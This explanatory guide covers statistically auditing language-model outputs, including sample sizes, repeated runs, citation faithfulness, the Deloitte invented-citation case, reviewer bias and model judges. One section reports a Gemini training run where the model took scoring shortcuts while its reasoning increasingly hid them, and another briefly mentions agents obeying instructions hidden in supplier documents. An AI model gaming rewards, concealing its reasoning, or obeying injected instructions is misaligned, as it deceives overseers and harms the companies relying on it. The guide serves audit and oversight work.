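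Suppose a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong. A randomly chosen output is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a system whose error rate is at the tolerable limit to have only a small chance of passing with a clean sample. At 95% confidence, that chance is at most 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − confidence and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

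n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable rate)

For a tolerable rate of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 outputs without an error. For 1%, it is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the auditor needs 299.

The formula does not include the population size. A sample of 59 gives almost the same assurance about 12,000 contracts as about 12 million. The formula slightly overstates the sample size needed when the sample is a large part of the population.

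If the auditor is willing to accept a few errors, the sample has to be larger. When the error rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k errors in a sample of n outputs is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The auditor adds up these chances for every acceptable number of errors and finds the smallest n for which the total is no more than 5%.

| Errors allowed | Tolerable rate 10% | Tolerable rate 5% | Tolerable rate 1% |
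|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The PCAOB suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less may be reasonable when an auditor wants to rely heavily on a control and has no other tests of it, and 10% or more when the auditor needs less assurance from the sample. In its example for a 5% limit, no errors in a sample of 60 may be acceptable, while two or more may not be. The example does not cover exactly one error. By the formula above, a system with a 5% error rate has a 19% chance of producing no more than one error in 60 outputs, well above the 5% to 10% risk that the standard mentions for auditors who prefer to quantify it.

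Plans that allow no errors need the fewest outputs, but good systems often fail them. A system that is wrong only 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing the 59-output test for a 5% limit. With 124 outputs and two errors allowed, the chance rises to 87%.

The auditor has to choose the sampling plan before seeing any results. Suppose an auditor would accept a system if 59 outputs contained no errors, but finds one. The auditor extends the sample to 93, allowing one error, then finds a second and extends it to 124, allowing two. Under this procedure, a system with a 5% error rate passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Drawing a fresh sample of 59 after each failure is worse, since such a system has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. Auditors can test in stages if they calculate the combined risk of all the stages at the start.

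### Error rates for the 12,000 contracts

Suppose that 1,140 of the model's 1,200 "yes" answers are right, and that it missed 100 leases among the 10,800 contracts it marked "no". The full results are:

| | Contains a lease | Contains no lease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered "yes" | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Model answered "no" | 100 | 10,700 | 10,800 |
| Total | 1,240 | 10,760 | 12,000 |

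Several different error rates describe the same results:

- 160 of the 12,000 answers are wrong, or 1.3%.
- 60 of the 1,200 "yes" answers are wrong, or 5%.
- 100 of the 10,800 "no" answers are wrong, or 0.9%.
- The model missed 100 of the 1,240 leases, or 8%.

A tolerable rate of "5%" is therefore ambiguous. The system meets it if the rate is a percentage of all answers or of the "no" answers, but fails it if the rate is the share of leases missed. For each kind of error, the auditor should state what the limit is a percentage of.

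A sample of 59 "no" answers has a 58% chance of containing no errors (0.9907⁵⁹). If it contains none, the auditor can correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the "no" answers are wrong. But 5% of 10,800 is 540 contracts, so the sample barely rules out 540 missed leases. If the model had missed that many and correctly found 1,140, it would have missed almost a third of the leases.

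A stricter limit requires a much larger sample. If the auditor will accept the model missing at most 2% of the leases, it can miss about 23, which is 0.21% of the "no" answers. The formula then gives a sample of about 1,400 contracts, with no errors allowed. The 0.95% limit calculated earlier for the 10,500 smaller "no" contracts requires a sample of 314. A model that missed half as many leases as that limit allows would still fail the 314-contract test 78% of the time, so the auditor may want a larger sample that allows a few errors.

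Starting from the leases is often more efficient. The auditor could use another source, such as bank records of regular monthly payments, to find 59 contracts that contain leases, and then look up the model's answers for them. If the model misses 8% of leases, this sample has a 99% chance of revealing at least one miss, compared with 42% for a sample of 59 "no" answers. However, leases with regular payments may be easier for the model to recognise than the haulage agreement, so the true miss rate could be higher than the rate in the sample.

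### Using strata to find missed leases

In the earlier example, the model missed leases in 40 of 400 haulage contracts. If the other 60 missed leases are spread over the remaining 10,400 "no" answers, a random sample of 59 "no" answers will probably include none of the missed leases, because only about two of the 59 will be haulage contracts. A separate sample of 29 haulage contracts has a 95% chance of including at least one.

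When the auditor samples some strata more heavily than others, the results need weighting. Say the auditor checks 100 haulage contracts and finds ten errors, then checks 300 of the others and finds two:

1. For haulage, the estimated number of missed leases is 10/100 × 400 = 40.
2. For the other contracts, it is 2/300 × 10,400 = 69.
3. The total is 109, or about 1% of the "no" answers.

An auditor who pooled the samples would find 12 errors in 400 contracts, or 3%, and estimate 324 missed leases, about three times too many. Under the FRC's standard, the result from one stratum applies only to that stratum, so a good result for office supplies is no evidence about haulage.

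The estimate of 109 is also uncertain. With two errors in 300, the true rate for the other contracts could be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence, which would mean more than 210 missed leases in that stratum alone. The auditor should compare the limit with this upper figure as well as with the estimate.

When a sample contains few errors, the method for calculating the margin of error matters. A common formula for the standard error, which measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the error rate in the sample. If a sample of 59 contains no errors, the formula gives zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 5% for the true error rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against approximations like the first formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred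 items, and one of its examples is a 20-question test of language models.

If the errors share a feature, such as all being in haulage contracts, the auditor can also check every contract with that feature. An auditor who read all 400 haulage contracts would find the 40 missed leases and would then need to estimate errors only in the other stratum.

### Why repeated runs do not count as new contracts

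Because the model's answers vary, a company might run 100 test contracts five times each and report results from 500 tests. But the five runs on each contract tend to succeed or fail together. If the model misreads a haulage agreement once, it will probably misread it again.

The correlation between runs, written ρ (rho), measures this. It is 0 if the runs on a contract are no more alike than runs on different contracts, and 1 if the runs on each contract are always all right or all wrong. With R runs per contract, the effective sample size is:

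total runs ÷ (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 500 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 500 ÷ 4.2, or about 119. The 500 runs carry roughly as much information as one run on each of 119 different contracts. Even repeating the runs on the same contracts indefinitely would only raise the figure to 125, which is 100 ÷ 0.8.

The denominator is called the design effect and comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of counting repeated measurements as independent. The usual remedy is to average the runs on each item and calculate the margin of error from those averages.

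Recent measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.8 is realistic. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models each judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On test items split about evenly between right and wrong answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all their test conditions, a standard error that treated the ten judgments as independent was typically about 2.7 times too small. These were fairly small models with published weights, so an auditor should measure the correlation for the system being audited rather than reuse these figures.

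Different contracts can be correlated too, for instance if they use the same template. If a sample of 300 contracts contains ten from each of 30 templates, and the correlation within a template is 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a similar effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger.

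### More contracts or more runs

An auditor who wants to know how many of the company's past answers were wrong has to check more of those answers. New runs of the system do not help with this, but they are useful for estimating how often it will be wrong in future.

In that case, the uncertainty comes partly from which contracts are in the test and partly from chance in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. They combine as follows, where N is the number of contracts and R the number of runs on each:

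variance of the estimated error rate = (variance between contracts + average variance within a contract ÷ R) ÷ N

Testing more contracts reduces both parts of the variance, whereas running each contract more times reduces only the part that comes from differences between runs on the same contract. Miller gives the example of a test where the model's chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

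In practice, repetition may help even less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all succeeded or all failed about 80% of the time. The median correlation between runs was 0.74. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model.

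Zhou and colleagues also found that treating all the runs as independent gave a margin of error about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide for performance on those 99 problems alone. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the conclusion covers only the contracts tested or also others like them.

The results apply to one programming test at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. Repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more borderline problems.

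Cost can also justify more runs. Checking a new contract may take a lawyer an hour, while another run costs very little. If the output is just "yes" or "no", the lawyer's answer can be compared with any number of runs at almost no extra cost. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per item:

R = √((variance within ÷ variance between) × (cost of a new item ÷ cost of a run))

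A correlation of 0.8 means that the variance within contracts is a quarter of the variance between them. If a lawyer's review costs £50 and a run costs 50p, the formula gives √(0.25 × 100), or five runs per contract. With a budget of £5,000, the auditor could test about 99 contracts once or 95 contracts five times. The second plan narrows the margin of error by about 7%, a modest but worthwhile gain. If someone has to read a long explanation after each run, extra runs cost much more and the advantage disappears.

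A small pilot shows whether repeating runs is worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per item, because a single run cannot show how much of the variation is due to chance. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a larger pilot that runs 100 randomly chosen items ten times each.

Changing the instructions or the model can reveal more than repeating the same run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) examined language models that rated how appropriately people expressed themselves in a second language. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, a single run of one model with one set of instructions scored 0.74, and five runs scored 0.78. Four runs, using two models with two sets of instructions each, scored 0.88. This helps an auditor mainly when staff write their own instructions or the company uses several models.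 If the company always uses one model with one fixed instruction, averaging in other models measures a system it does not use.

The test should also use the company's normal settings. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers vary less, because this changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature to zero triples the variance that repetition cannot remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the effects of choosing a particular model, temperature or scoring method do not average out within a single test design. If the company sometimes uses another setting, the auditor has to test that one too.

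### Testing every output with AI

An auditor with their own AI tool may be able to skip sampling and have the tool check all 12,000 contracts. This removes sampling risk, the risk that the sample differs from the population, but the tool could still misjudge a contract. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and notes that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement.

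Suppose the auditor's tool reads the 10,800 contracts marked "no". It detects 90% of the 100 missed leases and wrongly flags 3% of the other 10,700 contracts:

- It correctly flags 90 contracts and wrongly flags 321, for a total of 411.
- Only 22% of the flagged contracts contain a lease, so someone has to read all 411 to find the 90.
- Ten leases remain among the 10,389 contracts that the tool did not flag.

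The tool has made the search much easier, because the auditor can find 90% of the missed leases by reading 411 contracts. But the auditor does not know that only ten remain. If the auditor checked a random sample of 299 unflagged contracts and found no missed leases, that would show only that fewer than about 104 remain.

The auditor could try to work out the number of missed leases from the number of flags:

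estimated lease rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The tool flagged 3.81% of the contracts, so the estimated share of leases is (3.81% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%), or 0.93%, which gives the correct count of 100. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the auditor believed that rate was 3.5%, the estimate would be 38 leases, and if the auditor believed it was 2.5%, the estimate would be 161. To measure the false alarm rate precisely enough, the auditor would have to check a large sample by hand, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

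The 1,140 confirmed leases can help test the detection rate of the auditor's tool. However, the company's model found all of them, so they are probably easier to recognise than the 100 it missed. If both tools use the same underlying model, the auditor's tool may also miss most of those 100.

Under the IAASB's guidance on automated tools and techniques, *Addressing Exceptions & Performance Materiality When Using ATT* (2023), auditors should investigate the exceptions a tool flags to see whether they are real errors. They may test a sample of the exceptions if this gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all of them. According to the IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), some regulators worry that parts of the guidance would let auditors ignore a very large number of exceptions and go back to ordinary sampling. They argue that auditors cannot "unsee" what a tool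 has shown them. Auditors should therefore try the tool on a small batch first and adjust it if it raises too many false alarms, because they cannot ignore the flags from a full run.

### Sampling standards and the AICPA's 2025 guidance

The American and international sampling standards, AS 2315 and ISA 530, are older than language models. AS 2315 dates from 1983, and the present version of ISA 530 has applied in the UK since 2010 and was updated in September 2025. The IAASB's August 2026 proposals would not revise ISA 530, so auditors will probably apply the existing sampling rules to AI for some years.

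The two standards agree on most points. Both let auditors choose between statistical sampling, which uses random selection and probability theory, and nonstatistical sampling, which relies on judgment. The PCAOB states that a properly designed nonstatistical sample will ordinarily be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. Both standards require auditors to consider the cause of errors as well as their number.

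The American standard gives more specific numbers, including examples of tolerable rates and of a sample of 60 items without an error. It also covers samples that serve two purposes. For example, an auditor who reads a contract can check both the model's answer and the lease figure in the accounts. The sample has to be large enough for the more demanding test, and the auditor has to evaluate the two results separately. The international standard is stricter about when an auditor can dismiss an error as an anomaly, which matters more for systems whose errors may disappear on a second run.

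In October 2025 the AICPA published questions and answers on technology in audits, which its *TQA Section 8400.01−.08* (2026) page describes as nonauthoritative. They are more encouraging about testing whole populations. According to Ho's *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits*, they state that automated tools can reduce or eliminate sampling risk. In their example, a tool matches every sales invoice to a shipping record and a bank receipt, and the auditor investigates anything that does not match.

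A fixed rule can do that matching, but finding leases takes judgment, and a language model can miss leases or flag documents that aren't leases. The AICPA also notes that data analysis may not eliminate the need for sampling and that auditors can use the two together. With a language model, a sensible combination is for the tool to read everything and for auditors to investigate what it flags and randomly sample the rest.

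### Rare errors that do serious harm

Random samples of practical size almost never include very rare errors. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need almost 30,000 outputs. Yet a system that handles a million requests a day would make about 100 of these mistakes each day.

The lease finder could make such a mistake by marking an office tower's contract "no". A random sample of 299 of the 10,800 "no" answers has a 2.8% chance of including that contract. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to read 95% of the "no" answers. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor may be able to conclude that fewer than 1% of the "no" answers are wrong, but has almost no assurance that the office tower's contract isn't one of the errors.

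Under AS 2315, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, such as one that could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement. This is why they read the 300 largest contracts marked "no".

Auditors can also give larger items a greater chance of selection. The usual method weights each item by its recorded value, but a missed lease has a recorded value of zero. The auditor therefore needs another measure of size, such as total payments to the supplier. If the office tower accounts for 2% of payments under the "no" contracts, 150 selections weighted by payment have a 95% chance of including it, compared with 1.4% for a simple random sample of 150. Weighting by payment fails if the company has not yet paid anything, for instance because the lease starts next year, so the auditor should also look for large future commitments.

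Some errors are severe for reasons unrelated to size. An agent might send confidential prices to a competitor, or follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's document. The auditor can look for such errors by searching all the run records for unusual actions and by writing test cases designed to provoke them. A test case that provokes an error shows that the error is possible, but not how often it happens. Even if no test case provokes it, the error may still be possible in a situation that nobody thought of. If the harm would be serious enough, the company should have a control outside the model, such as software that blocks payments to unapproved accounts, and the auditor can test that control directly.

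An auditor who finds a severe error in a sample should investigate it even if the number of errors is within the limit. Suppose the plan allows two errors in 124 outputs, and the only error is an invented clause that led staff to remove a large lease from the register. The sample passes, but the auditor still has to find out why the model invented the clause and whether it did the same in other contracts.

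## Judging whether an output is right

A sample gives a reliable error rate only if someone correctly judges whether each output is right. Checking a sum takes a minute, but two experienced accountants might read the same clauses of the haulage agreement and disagree. How to check an output depends on the task and on how much the auditor needs to rely on the result.

### Five ways to check an output

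From strongest to weakest, the auditor can:

1. Recompute the output, or compare it with an outside fact. If the model extracted a monthly rent of £4,000, the auditor can look for payments of £4,000 in the bank statements.
2. Read the source document and see whether it contains what the output reports.
3. Form an independent answer before seeing the output, then compare the two.
4. Grade the output against written criteria.
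5. Read the output and consider whether it seems plausible.

An independent answer also involves reading the source, but it ranks third because people use it for questions the document alone does not settle, so the result depends on one person's judgement. A plausibility review comes last because language models are good at producing plausible text. It can reveal an absurd figure or a strange pattern across many outputs, but it is weak evidence that any one output is right.

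| Task | Example from the contracts | Suitable check | What the check can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The end date and monthly payment | Read the clause, and compare the payment with bank records | An amendment in another folder |
| Classification | Whether the contract contains a lease | An independent answer, using a written definition | A mistake in the definition itself |
| Summary | The company's main obligations | Read the contract and list its main points before reading the summary | Points that the reader also overlooked |
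| Professional judgement | Whether the company is reasonably certain to renew | Independent answers from two experts, then written criteria | An assumption that both experts share |

Outputs that call for professional judgement are the hardest to check because there may be more than one acceptable answer. The auditor can ask two experts to answer separately and then discuss any differences. If they still disagree, the auditor should record that the case has no settled answer, and should not count the model's output as wrong just because it matches only one of them. The share of such cases limits how precise any error rate can be. If experts cannot settle 5% of the cases, reporting an error rate of 2.3% makes little sense.

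Written criteria make the grading more consistent. For a renewal decision, the criteria might be that the output identifies the renewal option, considers the cost of moving, takes account of past renewals, and reaches a conclusion that follows from these facts. The auditor should decide in advance which failures make the output wrong regardless of the other scores. An output that invents a renewal option should fail even if it meets the other three criteria.

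### Testing for omissions

Checking every citation in a summary tests only what the summary contains, so the auditor has to start from the source to find omissions. Before reading a summary of a contract, for example, the auditor lists the points in the contract that matter for the summary's purpose, then checks whether the summary covers each one. If it covers 9 of the 12 points, it omits 25% of them, even if all its citations are correct.

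Auditors can also test for omissions by planting a clause. They insert an obligation to buy the trucks into a copy of the haulage agreement, run the system on that copy and check whether the summary mentions the obligation. They should put the clause in different places in different copies, including the annexes, since a system may handle some parts of a document better than others. This tests only whether the system omits similar clauses, so auditors still need to read some unaltered contracts in full.

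Sometimes the model omits a clause because it never received the text. A warning from the system can help, but it does not repair the output. In Rahman's tests with damaged evidence, a second stage examined the model's decision and a third tried to resolve the problem. Among correctly formatted outputs, the second stage always detected the damage, though it sometimes still gave false assurance. The third stage never recovered a successful result. The model itself classified these outcomes, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, when the system warns of missing text, someone should check the original contract, because asking the same model again with the same text will not recover the clause.

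### Three questions about a citation

An auditor can check whether a cited source exists by searching a catalogue, and whether it supports the statement by reading it. Checking whether the model relied on the source to produce the statement requires an experiment, because a model can reach an answer in some other way and then attach a source that happens to fit.

Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for supporting sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) that such citations cannot reflect how the model reached its answer. The auditor should therefore ask when the system adds its citations.

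### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the department's system for penalising welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. This was an assurance review, so the department was paying for a conclusion it could rely on. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

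According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, was reading the Deloitte report when he came across a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. The book does not exist, but the report cited it in six footnotes, each with page numbers.

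Documents released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a journalist's list of further errors. The report quoted a judge's words from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. It also misspelled the judge's name and gave the case the number of an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Before issuing the report, staff used language models to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the tool a full list of sources along with the draft citations. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

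The client missed them too. On 1 July, three days before the date of the final report, department staff emailed Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers, so none were about whether the cited works existed.

Looking up every reference in a source the tool did not write, such as a library catalogue, a journal's contents page or a court's database, would have caught the invented works. The department did this after the press enquiries, marking each reference in a table as "Accurate" or "Review required", with notes such as "This report does not exist". The table runs to footnote 141, so at five minutes per footnote the work would take about 12 hours. To catch the invented quotation, someone had to open the court order and look for paragraph 25. Neither check requires expertise in welfare law.

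Deloitte's staff could also have done a quicker first check by comparing the finished citations with the source list they had given the tool. This would have revealed any work the tool had added, but not errors already in the list.

In September the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded that Deloitte repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, according to letters in the department's second release (2025). The department also complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI had caused them. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and issued a corrected report that disclosed its use of AI. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the review and its use of AI among the topics of a hearing on 9 October.

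Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. It proposed replacing the invented book with a real chapter that Crawford had co-written. Replacing the source corrects the footnote but does not show what the conclusion was originally based on. A reader would also have to check that the chapter supports the sentence that cites it, since finding the chapter in a catalogue proves only that it exists.

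### Whether the source supports the statement

Another of Deloitte's citations gave the wrong title for a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney. The journalist objected that Deloitte had used the article to justify a modular computer system, when the article argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the difference "largely academic" and argued that a modular system could make decisions more flexible. Settling this dispute requires reading the article, not just looking up its title.

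To check whether a cited passage supports a sentence in the output, the auditor can split the sentence into separate claims and compare each with the passage. The passage may fully support a claim, partly support it, contradict it or not address it. For example, a clause that lets the haulier swap trucks during repairs only partly supports a claim that it can swap them at any time. That difference may determine whether the contract contains a lease.

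Software can help find the passage, but its support scores also need testing. Ozturk and Aydiner tested two automatic scores meant to distinguish sources that contradict a claim from sources that don't address it. Both got 0.008 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, which means they ranked almost every pair of examples in the wrong order.

### Whether the model relied on the source

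Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the model wrote. One kind of unfaithful citation, which they call "post-rationalisation", occurs when the model already has an answer and then looks for a document to match it.

They tested this with Command R+, a model built to answer questions from retrieved documents, using questions from real users and passages from Wikipedia:

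1. The model answered each question from five passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, usually only two to four tokens long, and added it to another passage.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when the passage was random. The paper summarises this as a finding that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. But the 57% measures how often one model followed a planted phrase, not how many citations are unfaithful in normal use.

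A later experiment added a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also measured how often the model cited the passage without the planted phrase, and subtracted:

rate caused by planting = citation rate with the phrase − citation rate without it

The researchers used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted four words at a time. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

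For passages that were relevant but uncited, the rate was between 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. When the model had already cited the altered passage for another sentence, it cited that passage somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. That high rate was not evidence of post-rationalisation, because the model cited the passage 100% of the time in the control, which left out the planted words.

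Khan and Bhuyan then tested three models that other developers had trained from the same starting model by rewarding correct answers. None had clearly more faithful citations, and one was slightly worse on one set. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. So better answers do not guarantee more faithful citations.

Both experiments can be interpreted another way. Once the researchers have added the words, the passage does contain them, so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check the cases by hand to see which explanation fitted.

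An auditor checking only one contract can usually leave the third question open. If the clause exists and supports the answer, the answer is right however the model reached it. Whether the model relied on the clause matters more when the auditor wants to predict how the system will handle other contracts. A model that recognises familiar wording and then finds a clause to cite may do well on standard leases but miss the unusual clause in the haulage agreement.

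The auditor can test whether an answer relies on the source by changing the source. For example, the auditor could copy the agreement and change only one thing, giving the haulier a real right to swap the trucks at any time. The model's answer should then change from yes to no. Since answers also vary by chance, the auditor should run both versions several times. In a small test of this kind, Ozturk and Aydiner changed a value in the source, and the answer reflected the new value in all five cases. That is encouraging but limited, because with only five cases the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

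### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many systems explain their answers, and some write out their reasoning step by step. The FRC's guidance suggests using this reasoning to help interpret the output. It can show the auditor which clause to read and which definition of a lease the model applied. But the reasoning is also model output and may leave out whatever determined the answer.

Google published an example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a good score without doing the task properly. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run,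 while wording about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The run was small and did not produce a model for release, so these percentages do not apply to other systems. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But even at the start of the penalized run, the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine.

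A model's stated reasoning is more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. If it cites a clause that does not exist or applies the wrong definition, the auditor has good reason to distrust the output. Reasoning with no visible mistake is only weak evidence that the output is right. The auditor can treat each factual step as a claim to check against the contract. A claim that passes is evidence because the auditor verified it, and the model's explanation adds little.

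A system's stated reasoning is especially weak evidence that a factor did not affect its decision. If a system that screens job applicants never mentions age in its explanations, age may still have influenced its scores. To test this, the auditor can change an applicant's age, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores over several runs.

### Human reviewers and automation bias

Organisations often rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. People at both Deloitte and its client reviewed Deloitte's report, and none of them caught the invented book. Even people who were looking for errors were inconsistent. The report misnumbered one Commonwealth Ombudsman report five times, citing it as No 3 of 2017 instead of No 2. The department's table marked three of these citations for review and the other two as accurate.

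A machine's answer can strongly influence even an experienced expert. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

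Auditors can also trust AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An auditor might therefore accept a model's convenient "no lease" too easily and dismiss its inconvenient warning.

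Changing the order of work can help reviewers detect wrong outputs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI suggestion, for instance by making their own decision before seeing it. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so reviewers under time pressure may look for ways around them. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, and the effect could be larger or smaller in audit work.

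For the supplier contracts, this suggests hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. If that takes too long for every contract, the company can do it for a random sample and for the types of contract where errors would matter most.

The company can also measure how well its reviewers detect errors by taking contracts with known answers, giving some of them wrong verdicts and mixing them into the normal work. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, the share of errors that other checks miss in the formula for the tolerable error rate is 40%. The limit for the lease finder then rises from 0.95% to about 2.4%. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere between 36% and 81%, and at 36% the limit would be only 1.5%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, and the company must remove them before the results reach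 the lease register.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades the outputs of another model. It can grade thousands of outputs in the time a person needs for a few, but someone has to check how often its grades are right.

In an early test, which Zheng and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), people and models compared pairs of answers to 80 open-ended questions and chose the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Current models are much more capable, but the test measured which answers were preferred, not whether they were correct. Someone may prefer an answer that clearly explains why the haulage agreement contains no lease, even though it does contain one.

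A useless judge can also agree with human graders most of the time. In the earlier example, 160 of the lease finder's 12,000 answers were wrong. A judge that approved every answer would agree with a perfect human grader 98.7% of the time but detect none of the errors. The auditor therefore needs both the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs that it flags.

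The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

Choosing a judge from another developer may reduce the risk that both models make the same mistake, but does not remove it. The auditor can also give the judge the original contract and a written definition, and withhold the first model's explanation so it cannot influence the grade. A better safeguard is to have people grade some of the outputs that the judge approved, because the approved outputs will include the mistakes that both models share.

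### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The formula that estimated the number of missed leases from an AI tool's flags also works for a model judge. It allows for both the errors that the judge misses and the correct outputs that it flags. If t is the true error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

flagged rate = d × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

true error rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

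Suppose a judge flags 8% of outputs, detects 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The true error rate is (8% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 4%. The numbers for 10,000 outputs show why:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Right outputs | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The flagged rate is twice the true error rate, and 60% of the flagged outputs are right.

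The auditor must measure the judge's detection and false-alarm rates on outputs that people have graded, preferably without seeing the judge's verdict. If another model supplied the "correct" grades, a mistake shared by both models would count as a correct verdict. The graded outputs must also resemble the ones the auditor applies the correction to, because rates measured on office-supply contracts, for example, may be wrong for haulage contracts.

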